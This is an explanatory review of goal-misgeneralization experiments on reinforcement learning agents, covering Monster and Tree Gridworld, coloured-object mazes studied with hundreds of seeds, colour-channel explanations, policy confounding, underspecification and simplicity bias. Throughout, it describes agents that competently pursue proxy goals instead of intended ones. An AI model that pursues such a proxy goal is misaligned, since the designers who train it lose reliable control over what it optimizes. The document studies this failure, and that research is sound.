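Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. Others trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, long enough to destroy all the monsters and then concentrate on apples. Shah and colleagues tested all the agents for 200 steps. Those trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and finished with more shields and fewer apples than those trained in 200-step episodes. They did eat some apples, and Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. The agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes.

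In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum exchanges, Kaufmann asked how much coaxing such results had taken. Rohin Shah replied from memory that the examples found "in the wild", such as the agent that followed a bot from sphere to sphere in the wrong order, had needed none. For Monster Gridworld, the team had the mechanism in mind from the beginning but had to adjust the set-up quite a bit to get reasonably clean results. At first the agents just ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster. Shah also recalled many other ideas that never worked well enough for the paper.

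In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. This protects the average from outliers, but it also makes it harder to tell what share of agents learned the proxy, because that share should include the outliers. If one agent in ten had learned to switch completely to apples once the monsters were gone, it might well have scored best, and the researchers would have dropped it.

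Another of their examples shows that the share of seeds that learn a proxy goal can depend on when you count. In Tree Gridworld, an agent gets +1 for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously, without separate episodes. At first, chopping better brings it more reward, but it eventually clears nearly all the trees, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues show one run, picked at random, and report the same phenomenon with other seeds, though they don't say how many. If you classified the run they show at the point of deforestation, you would record the proxy goal of chopping as fast as possible, whereas much later you would record the intended goal of chopping sustainably. When they changed the rules so that trees could die out permanently, the agent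 never recovered.

The episodes people see may also be selected. On their paper's website, Shah and colleagues label their CoinRun and Monster Gridworld videos "cherry-picked" and link to randomly selected ones. The cherry-picked videos show the behaviour more clearly, but the random ones are a better guide to how an agent usually behaves.

Choosing a game because it is likely to mislead agents doesn't bias the proxy share for that game if the researchers report every seed, but it does make the game a poor guide to other tasks. Choosing recipes by their results is a bigger problem. Suppose a team tries 20 recipes, each with a proxy share of 20%, and trains one agent with each. About four agents will pursue the proxy, and describing only those four would make the proxy look inevitable. Retraining each of the four recipes from ten new seeds would almost certainly expose the mistake, since the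 chance that all ten agents from a given recipe pursue the proxy is about one in ten million.

Ten seeds are a weaker safeguard when the share of agents that pursue the proxy is high but not overwhelming. If that share is 80%, all ten agents will pursue the proxy about 11% of the time. A team that tried 20 such recipes with ten seeds each would expect this result from about two of them, and would be most tempted to publish those two. This is less of a worry for the CoinRun result because Shah and colleagues repeated a demonstration that another team had already chosen. To learn how common the problem is across tasks, they propose testing agents with changes to features that stay fixed during training, and estimating what fraction of those features lead to goal misgeneralization.

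## Runs that split: mazes with coloured objects

With some training setups, different runs produce agents that pursue different goals. The best evidence comes from a maze with a yellow line, which Langosco and colleagues built alongside CoinRun and the corner maze. Their results looked uniform, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and found that agents trained with the same setup could pursue different objects.

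In CoinRun and the corner maze, an agent can learn a direction or a place instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues ruled that out here by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place in every training level. The agent could recognize the goal only by its colour or shape, which were equally reliable guides. In the test described earlier, it occasionally got stuck in a corner but chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 cases (95% interval about 82% to 94%). This figure appears to describe a single agent, so the interval applies to how often that agent chooses the gem, not to how many seeds would produce agents like it.

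### Rebuilding the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started with the original code and settings and found that shrinking the picture often erased the line or the gem. The largest mazes have 25×25 squares, each only 2 or 3 pixels wide in the picture the agent receives. Objects that survived the shrinking were one to four coloured pixels in size. A line is hard to tell from a gem at that size, so the original maze probably favoured colour over shape.

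The artwork also differed in ways nobody had intended to test. The yellow line was a slightly different shade from the yellow gem, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

An agent that often can't see its goal might learn a way of searching for it, such as following the left-hand wall. Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise this possibility for the original maze, and some of their agents seem to have learned something similar. When both objects were invisible, these agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent that sees neither object but searches well could therefore be misclassified as a fairly competent agent with no preference.

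The rebuilt maze always has 5×5 squares and fills the whole picture, so each square is about 13 pixels wide, enough for a recognizable shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours: black, red, green, blue, yellow, purple, cyan and white. To make sure every agent finished learning, they trained each one for 10 million steps, a twentieth as many as Langosco and colleagues used. The first agent they trained this way preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original agent did.

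They then trained six batches of agents, varying only the seed within each batch. Three batches of 100 agents each learned to reach a yellow line, on textured, black or grey backgrounds. Two batches of 100 each learned to reach a red line, on black or grey backgrounds, and a batch of 512 learned to reach a white line on a black background. Across all the tests, the agents played more than 10 million episodes.

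Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe their scatter plots with words such as "most" and "many" instead of counts, so the shares for these recipes are approximate. They released their code, so anyone could rerun the tests and count the agents.

### The same 100 agents with three different lines

The first batch trained on textured backgrounds like those in the original game. Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Several others were competent but had no preference.

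Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. Agent-3016, named after its seed, went for the green line and Agent-3472 went for the yellow gem, though both were fully competent and had been trained the same way. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, but some became less competent.

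The agents did not change between these tests, so their different choices must come from the objects in each test. If the designer wanted agents to seek lines, and we treat "go to yellow things" as the proxy goal, the proxy share would be high in the test with the red line and considerably lower in the test with the green one. Neither figure is the true share for the training recipe. An agent that sought yellow things would choose the gem in all three tests, and one that sought lines would never choose it, so agents that switched between tests had learned something else.

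This also helps explain why Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across seeds in the original experiment. If most agents prefer the gem to a red line, we would expect a small sample to look uniform. A green line might well have given a different impression. If a third of agents prefer the green line and the rest prefer the gem, the chance that ten agents would all make the same choice is less than 2%. Using a red test line may therefore have hidden most of the variation between seeds.

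### Yellow as red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. The network receives the picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, which record the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. There is no yellow channel, so a pure yellow line has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one.

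On a black background, where every channel is zero, the red and green channels contain the same line in the same place. An agent can find its goal by using the red channel, the green channel or both. All three methods earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't favour any of them.

The methods give different results only when the test objects are in other colours. The table shows what an agent using a single channel would see on a black background.

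| Objects in the test | Agent using only red | Agent using only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Line and gem | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Line and gem |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

When an agent that uses only the green channel chooses between a red line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem and goes there, so it seems to care about colour. When it chooses between a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both objects, equally bright, and in that channel the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. The agent goes to the line and now seems to care about shape, although its method hasn't changed. An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite in each test.

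An apparent preference for shape can therefore depend on which colour channel the agent learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization in these tests happens mostly through colour, but their explanation still requires shape to play some part. An agent that responded only to brightness in the green channel would not favour the green line over the gem, because both are equally bright there. To choose the line consistently, it must also respond to shape, or to something that goes with it, such as how much of the square the object fills. The channel could vary from seed to seed while many agents share some sensitivity to shape.

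Agents that use both channels are harder to predict. The yellow gem appears in both channels and a red or green line in only one, and this difference might be enough to attract such an agent to the gem. If the agent is also sensitive to shape, colour and shape would pull it in opposite directions and could leave it with no clear preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the red and green lines gave such different results in the first batch because of the background textures. The textures are not equally bright in the three colour channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. This would explain the results if the yellow line was usually easier to see in the green channel, because more agents would then learn to use green. Those agents would choose the gem over a red line but might choose a green line over the gem.

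### Black and grey backgrounds

To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where the red and green channels show the yellow line equally well. If the textures had caused the difference between the red and green lines, it should mostly disappear. The results for the two lines against the yellow gem did look much more alike. This is good evidence that the backgrounds mattered, although the new batch was also easier to interpret in general because the textures no longer partly hid the objects.

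These agents then chose between a red line and a green line, which differed only in colour. About as many agents preferred the red line as the green one. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

This is the clearest case of seeds producing different goals. The test measures how much the agents differ from one another, but it doesn't show how many learned a proxy goal. The agents had trained on yellow lines, and neither object in the test was yellow. Both choices are correct if the designer wanted agents to seek lines of any colour, and both are wrong if the designer wanted yellow lines.

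The two groups also differed in competence. Agents that preferred the red line took longer to reach an object, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the maze walls, or even of the mouse that represents the agent, might be responsible. This difference could distort a count that leaves out incapable agents. Suppose 45 agents prefer each line. If 15 of those that prefer red fail the competence test, the count would include 30 that prefer red and 45 that prefer green, and an even split would look like a 60% majority for green.

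Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on grey backgrounds, which make every coloured line visible in all three channels. A yellow line, for example, is brighter than the background in the red and green channels and darker in the blue one. The difference between the red and green lines disappeared here too, as the researchers expected. But many more agents lost competence in the tests, whether they had trained on a yellow line or a red one. Making the goal visible in more channels gives an agent more ways to find it in training, but it also lets a change of colour alter the goal's appearance in more channels at once. This might explain the loss, though nobody has tested it.

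### How much the channels explain

If the choice of channel explains the agents' behaviour, an agent's choice in one test should predict its choice in another. An agent that prefers a green line to a red one probably relies on the green channel. It should therefore see a yellow gem better than a red line, and prefer the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this for the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds by fitting a linear model to the two preference rates.

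The agents' preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75). Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected.

Most of the other 44% must reflect real differences between agents. With 1,000 episodes per test, sampling noise is at most 1.6 percentage points, which would account for only about 1% of the variation if the standard deviation between agents is around 20 points.

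Part of it could come from fitting a straight line. An agent that relies equally on red and green might prefer the gem almost as strongly as one that uses only green, because the gem appears in both channels and the red line in only one. The preference for the gem would then rise quickly as agents use more green and level off near 80%, the highest rate possible given accidental contact. A curve might fit this pattern considerably better than a straight line.

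The correlation could also overstate the role of the channels, because both tests include a red line. Any agents that avoided red lines for another reason, such as mistaking them for walls, would choose the green line in one test and the gem in the other, whichever channel they had learned to use in training. The choice between the green line and the yellow gem helps to separate these explanations, because agents that rely on the green channel should prefer the green line, while a dislike of red lines would make no difference there. The agents that preferred the green line to the gem were often the same ones that preferred it to the red line, which supports the channel explanation, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't say how often.

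At least one agent, Agent-8894, doesn't fit this pattern. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. If it used only the green channel, it couldn't have detected the red line and should have gone to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both features, and that it preferred green but gave more weight to the line shape. (They place this agent in opposite corners of the same plot in two parts of their paper, but give the same order of preferences both times.) For a designer who wanted agents to seek lines, Agent-8894 would be better than most of the others, although its training differed only in the seed.

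### A split with only one channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization based on the channel explanation. But when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. They write that they don't know how to explain this.

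In the red channel, the yellow line and the red gem are equally bright and differ only in shape. An agent that has learned the shape of its goal should go to the line. An agent that has learned only to seek areas that are bright in the red channel should have no preference. Neither kind of agent would consistently choose the gem.

The green channel might still be involved. The yellow line appears in that channel and the red gem doesn't, and the agents never saw a goal in it during training. Some of these agents seem to steer around green lines. If the green in a yellow line has the same effect, they would avoid it and go to the gem, while agents that don't avoid green would go to the line because of its shape. We could check this without training new agents, by seeing whether the agents that most avoided a green line were also the ones that chose the red gem over the yellow line.

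Whatever the explanation, removing the choice of channel wasn't enough to make the agents in this batch agree. The batch also included Agent-1983, one of the strangest agents in the study, which slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem and competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one. It had only been rewarded for reaching a red line, which doesn't appear in the blue channel.

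### One agent in 512

After noticing unusual agents in many of their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a larger batch to look for more. They chose a white line on a black background because white appears equally in all three colour channels, which gives agents more ways to learn the same task. They trained 512 agents and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. For each pair, they recorded the agent's preference rate and mean episode length, which gave them 22 numbers per agent.

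The rare agents differed in preferences and competence. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel, but it strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line from their training to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 was highly capable in every test and never showed a colour preference. Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when a maze contained two white lines, even though it had trained on mazes with one.

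Agent-439, the most striking case for goal misgeneralization, was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was also highly capable. If the intended goal is to reach lines, a designer who trained only a few agents this way would almost certainly not see one like it. But Agent-439 is the only agent that clearly learned the intended goal if that goal is to reach white objects.

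One agent in 512 is about 0.2%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. We can therefore conclude little more than that such agents exist and are rare. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 512, a second batch of 512 agents would have a 37% chance of containing none.

How Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 is another reason for caution. They searched all 22 numbers with several clustering and outlier-detection tools, and also by sorting, then reported what stood out. They hadn't decided beforehand to count agents that prefer a white gem to a yellow line. In a search that broad, some agent will always have the most extreme value in each test, and many patterns could have caught their attention. The interval assumes they chose the pattern before seeing the results, so it makes the rate look better established than it is.

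Agent-439's preference is very unlikely to be an accident of testing. The batch produced 5,632 preference rates, each measured over 1,000 episodes, so the largest error from chance alone would probably be about 6 points, far too small to make an indifferent agent appear to have a strong preference. An error of that size could explain some subtler patterns, though. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but its rates were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss this circular pattern as almost certainly a statistical artefact. To estimate how rare agents like Agent-439 are, researchers would need to choose a definition and then count how many agents meet it in a new batch.

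### Shape in the white-line batch

The results for the white line also limit what the channel explanation can account for. If each agent used only one of the three channels, picked at random, about a third of the 512 agents would use only blue. A yellow line doesn't appear in the blue channel, so those agents would detect only the white gem and go to it. About 170 agents would then behave like Agent-439, but only one did.

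Other results suggest that most agents did take blue into account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek single out Agent-56 and Agent-3824 because, unlike most of the other agents, they did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, and the two lines differ only in the blue channel. Yet when the white object was a gem instead of a line, almost none of the competent agents strongly preferred it to the yellow line. The most likely reason is that most of these agents used several channels together and also gave considerable weight to shape.

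A designer who wanted agents to seek lines would therefore see a much lower proxy share in this batch than in the first, where most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training recipe, because the test objects differ too. In this batch, the yellow test line shares two of the white training line's three colour channels, whereas in the first, the red test line shares only one of the yellow training line's two. The closer colour match may have made the line easier for an agent to recognize. Brown and Young found that shape tends to outweigh colour in their mazes, though they used only one seed per training history.

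### How far the result might extend

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their explanation may not apply elsewhere. Their maze might be too simple for agents to learn a meaningful general idea of colour or shape, and they expect more complex agents that work from pictures to show a real preference between the two. They also note that pure colours, which appear in only one or two channels, are rare in real images.

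The second point matters for the even split between red and green lines. A pure yellow line on a black background looks the same in the red and green channels, so neither channel is more useful to the agent. In a photograph, a yellow object usually has some blue in it and different amounts of red and green, and its surroundings vary. One channel might then be more informative, which could lead more seeds to learn the same method. Changing the background to grey or a texture was enough to alter the results.

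The rare agents raise a different problem, because a designer who trains only one large model can't tell how unusual it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite language models retrained from different seeds, whose scores on a measure of gender bias varied and included visible outliers. They think similar outliers could exist among the most advanced AI models, but that training enough copies to find out would be infeasible.

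## How a random seed changes a training run

The 512 agents that trained on a white line differed only in their seeds, which set the starting weights and the levels. A run also has less obvious sources of randomness. Small random differences can grow during training, but they can change an agent's skill or style without changing its goal.

### Where chance enters

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five sources of randomness. The program draws the network's starting weights at random. The environment may also be random, for example when a generator draws a new maze. The policy usually gives each action a probability and the program draws an action accordingly, so an agent can act differently in the same position. The program updates the weights using small groups of recorded steps, which it picks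 at random. The fifth source is the graphics processor, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them to a slightly different total.

Setting a seed doesn't automatically make the processor's calculations repeatable. Nagarajan and colleagues made them repeatable and gave each of the other sources of randomness its own random number generator. Repeated runs then ended with identical weights, although a different type of processor could still change the result. They then varied one source at a time, training five agents per source on the Atari game Breakout, and found that a single source could substantially affect performance.

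A very small difference at the start of training can change a network's predictions. In an experiment on image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) slightly changed one starting weight and kept everything else the same. After a short training run, the altered and unaltered networks differed on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions.

### Early behaviour and later data

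Those image classifiers all learned from the same pictures. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, so an early chance event also affects what it learns from later. Suppose two untrained agents start in the same maze, with one exit on the left and another on the right. The first finds the left exit by chance, and PPO makes the moves that led there more probable. The agent then goes left more often, gets more practice on that side and may rarely see the right. The second agent finds the right exit first, and the same process makes it favor the right. Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth of small differences a cascading effect.

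When a generator produces the mazes, the agent can't choose which one comes next, but its behaviour still determines which parts of each maze it sees and can affect how many mazes it sees. With a fixed number of steps, an agent that needs 100 steps per maze will get through a tenth as many mazes as one that needs 10.

### Policy confounding

An agent's behaviour can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

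A trained agent might take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It then no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can infer the signal from the path it is on. This link comes from the agent's own habit, since the maze lets an agent take the upper path after either signal. Relying on it doesn't hurt performance as long as the agent keeps to its paths.

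Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that had seen green ended up on the lower path and could no longer choose the correct goal. During training with PPO, performance on the icy version improved at first, then fell as the agents settled into fixed routes.

The formal definition compares observing a situation with creating it. Let Φ(s) be the features of situation s that the agent uses, π its policy and a its next action. The policy confounds these features if, for some situation and action,

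R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch holds for what the agent will observe next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent's own behaviour brings about those features. On the right, "do" means that an experimenter sets the features and allows every situation compatible with them, including ones the agent never reaches by itself. If the only feature is "at the green goal", the left side is always +1. The right side can be +1 or −1, because the experimenter could put the agent there after a purple signal.

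More varied experience weakens the habit. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, including experience from earlier policies. These agents handled the ice well when they stored 100,000 steps but got worse when they stored only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but it wasn't enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

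A seed could plausibly change what an agent relies on by changing which routes it learns. The maze has several equally short pairs of routes, and chance events early in training could lead agents with different seeds to different pairs. An agent can forget the signal early only if its two routes share no squares. Suau and colleagues report averages over ten seeds, which don't show whether the agents differed in this way.

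The failure on the ice would probably count as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because an agent that has forgotten the signal can't tell which goal is right. It still looks like goal misgeneralization, because the agent walks competently to the wrong place. The source of the correlation also differs from CoinRun, where the designers always put the coin at the end of the level. *Breaking Habits* (2025) draws a similar contrast with learning by imitation, where the agent doesn't help create the misleading correlations.

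### Differences in skill

Three studies from 2026 show how much runs with the same training setup can differ, though in none of them could agents choose between an intended goal and a proxy. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained 20 agents from different seeds in an empty 8×8 grid. Each agent received its own position and that of a goal square, and earned a reward only if it reached the square within 16 steps. After 500 training episodes, Dash turned off random exploration and tested every agent on all 4,032 combinations of start and goal. The mean success rate was 44%, but individual agents ranged from 26% to 67%.

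Training success predicted these test results poorly. Seeds 11 and 12 succeeded in 49% and 51% of their last 100 training episodes, but scored 26% and 65% in the test. Across all 20 seeds, success in those last training episodes accounts for only about 20% of the variation in test success (a correlation of 0.45). A rate based on 100 episodes has a standard error of about 5 points, which weakens the correlation somewhat but can't explain seed 11's 23-point drop.

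Loops might explain part of the drop. Without exploration, an agent with a given goal always makes the same move from the same square, so it either reaches the goal or gets trapped in a loop. Dash shows one agent that reached a certain square from everywhere in the grid but usually failed to reach a square diagonal to it, because most of its paths ended in a loop. Late in training, 5% of moves were still random, so an agent had a better than even chance of making at least one random move in 16 steps. Such a move could free it from a loop.

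The test used the same grid and goals as training, so the results show that seeds can matter even when the task stays the same. They aren't evidence that the agents learned different goals, because the program gives each agent its goal and failing to reach it is a capability failure.

The second study found a sharper split. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained agents to solve equations one algebraic step at a time, using 10,000 equations for training and 1,000 others for validation and testing. With the standard recipe, three of five runs "escaped" and scored at least 27%, with a best score of 83%, while the other two "stalled" at 10% or less. No run of any recipe scored between 10% and 27%.

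The stalled agents did learn, but at least 85% of the training steps they took towards a solution were on the class of equations that was easiest during training. They solved almost none of the equations in the four classes that require a change of variables, and on new equations they tended to repeat the same one or two steps. The successful agents spread their solutions much more evenly across the classes. This looks like the feedback described above, in which early success on easy problems leads to more practice on them, though O'Keeffe does not claim to have proved the cause. When the training schedule favoured classes on which the agent was improving, more agents escaped (six of eight), but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

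Two clusters of scores are therefore not evidence of two goals. The stalled agents also did worse in training, so this split was visible before the test, unlike the one in Dash's grid. The seed didn't fully determine the result. When O'Keeffe repeated six runs of a smaller version with the same settings and seeds, scores changed by 7.9 percentage points on average and by 25.3 at most.

### Differences in behaviour

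Agents can also succeed equally well in different ways. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) compared three ordinary training runs in which agents learned to make a simulated cheetah run. One cheetah started with a small hop, another started by walking, and the third started with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. In all three runs trained with their method, QED, the cheetah started with the same wide jump.

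QED uses a setting called the temperature to control how random the agent's actions are. Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 9, and another values them at 9 and 10. At a temperature of 0.1, each run almost always picks the action it values more highly, so the two runs behave in opposite ways. At a temperature of 10, the first run picks the first action 52.5% of the time and the second run picks it 47.5% of the time. Hussing and colleagues proved more generally that if the temperature is at least the largest difference between the two runs' values divided by a constant κ, then the action probabilities of the two runs have a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, of at most 2κ.

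A run has no access to the values learned in another run, so QED trains two critics within each run and uses their disagreement as a substitute for disagreement between runs. The temperature is high while the critics disagree and falls as they converge.

Across 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 with little loss of reward. The strongest settings reduced reward by about 5% with one underlying algorithm and more than 10% with the other, and learning was slower. Variation in reward fell by up to half, but only with the first algorithm. In tasks with many joints to control, the runs often still differed too much, by Hussing and colleagues' standard, to behave similarly over many steps.

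It's unclear whether QED would make agents' goals more alike, because it measures divergence only in situations the trained agents visit. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right could have identical action probabilities, and so zero divergence. Even if QED made goals more uniform, it might do so by giving every agent the proxy goal.

### Underspecification

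These differences are an example of underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Ordinary test scores don't distinguish between these models, so chance can decide which one training produces. Researchers had already studied underspecification in several forms when D'Amour and colleagues tested for it in 2020 and found it in every application they examined.

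D'Amour and colleagues use a model of an epidemic as one example. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first leads to a forecast of about 30% of the population infected at the peak, and the second to about 15%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

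D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the wrong solution scores better on the training data than the right one. In those cases, they would expect identically trained models to share the same defect. But agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the training data favored one solution. CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level is underspecified, yet nearly every run seems to learn to go right, presumably because of biases built into the network and algorithm. They likewise treat retraining with new seeds as a conservative test, since it reaches only some of the possible solutions.

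### Separating weights from levels

Each new seed in the coloured-object mazes changed both the starting weights and the levels, so the results can't show which mattered more.

Varying one source of chance at a time would help, but the results are easy to misread. *The FID Lottery* (2026) did this for an image generator with three sources. The standard deviation of its quality score between runs was 0.336 when only the noise added during training varied, 0.294 for starting weights and 0.221 for data order. If these effects were independent, they would combine to about 0.50, but varying everything together gave 0.44. The effects overlap, so each source adds less variation to the others than its result alone suggests. Similarly, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found a standard deviation of 0.158% in accuracy when only the starting weights varied and 0.160%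 when everything did. Varying only the data order might produce a similar spread, so this result doesn't show that data order has almost no effect.

Researchers could learn more from a crossed design, in which they train an agent on each of the 100 combinations of ten sets of starting weights and ten sequences of levels. This would take no more computing time than one of the batches of 100 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained. The weights and levels would need separate seeds because, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns, changing the network can also change what the environment generates if the whole program uses one seed.

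Suppose 50 of the 100 agents pursue the proxy. If the initial weights determine the goal, all ten agents that started with the same weights will learn the same goal, whatever levels they trained on. If the levels determine it, the same will be true of the ten agents that trained on the same levels. Real results would be less clear, because with ten agents per set of weights, chance alone could easily produce anything from two to eight that pursue the proxy.

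If neither the weights nor the levels alone predict the goal, their combination might matter, or the result might depend on something else, such as the actions drawn during training. Training a second agent on each combination of weights and levels, while changing only the other random elements, would help distinguish these explanations. If the two agents usually learned the same goal, that would suggest the combination matters, whereas matching only about half the time would suggest the other random elements do. This would double the computing time.

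Experiments outside reinforcement learning that crossed starting weights with data orders suggest that both can matter. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) combined three data orders with five sets of starting weights. The two factors had a similar influence on accuracy with unfamiliar kinds of data, and neither affected accuracy on familiar data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that the combination can determine how well a network generalizes. They trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about the positions of cities, then gave each the same further training on a new task. The networks had nearly the same error after the first stage, but their accuracy on an unfamiliar version of the new task ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then recombined the starting weights and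 data orders of ten runs. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights or its data order would do when paired with those of another run.

In reinforcement learning, randomness during training may affect the result much more than the starting point does. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) took ten combinations of starting weights and initial experience in control tasks and trained two agents from each, with all other randomness independent. The two agents' rewards were almost uncorrelated. The experiment measured only reward, but if goals behave the same way, two maze agents with the same starting weights and training levels would often end up with different preferences.

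## Why one feature wins: salience, chance and training order

A random seed can change which goal an agent learns only if the rest of the training setup doesn't already determine it, and often the setup nearly does. When two features of an object predict reward equally well, a network usually comes to rely on the one it learns more easily. Training then does little to make it learn the other.

### Simple, large and frequent features

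The best evidence comes from image classifiers, which are quick to train many times. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to work out the label. It then tested the networks on drawings that broke this pattern, for example by combining the shape from one class with the colour from another. Networks of three quite different designs all relied mainly on colour, and two of the designs used almost nothing else. When colour was left out, size took its place. Each design was trained with ten random seeds, which gave it different starting weights, and the ranking of the features hardly changed between seeds.

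In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how well colour, shape and texture could be read from networks' internal activity. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The neglected feature was sometimes harder to read after training than before, so training can suppress a useful feature as well as fail to learn it.

A feature's size also affects how much a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label equally well. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the networks relied on its colour. When the circle was large enough, they favoured its colour even if the square's colour was the better predictor. Frequency has a similar effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural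 Networks* (2018) showed for a simplified network that features present in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones.

Researchers have two main explanations for why simple features win. One is that more weight settings produce a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. Scimeca and colleagues found this for colour. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, makes the same conjecture about CoinRun, where "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

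If the order in which a network learns features matters, so does the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimizers in simple linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the others one by one. An idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer, learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first. A feature's salience therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on the image.

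More training data doesn't necessarily help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule p that minimizes

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the cost in bits per example of its prediction errors. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.01 bits per example. It becomes the better choice after 100,000 examples. If both rules predict equally well, the saving is zero and no amount of data makes up for the extra complexity. An agent whose training levels never separate two goals is in that position. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured digits, where networks changed features in the predicted order, but they did not test it on reinforcement learning agents.

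### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature first can prevent a network from learning another, an effect researchers call gradient starvation. In a standard classifier with two labels, each training example contributes a gradient proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. When the network gives both labels equal probability, m is 0 and this factor is 0.5. If one quickly learned feature raises m to 5, the factor falls to 0.007, about 75 times smaller, which leaves very little gradient for learning any feature the network hasn't learned by then.

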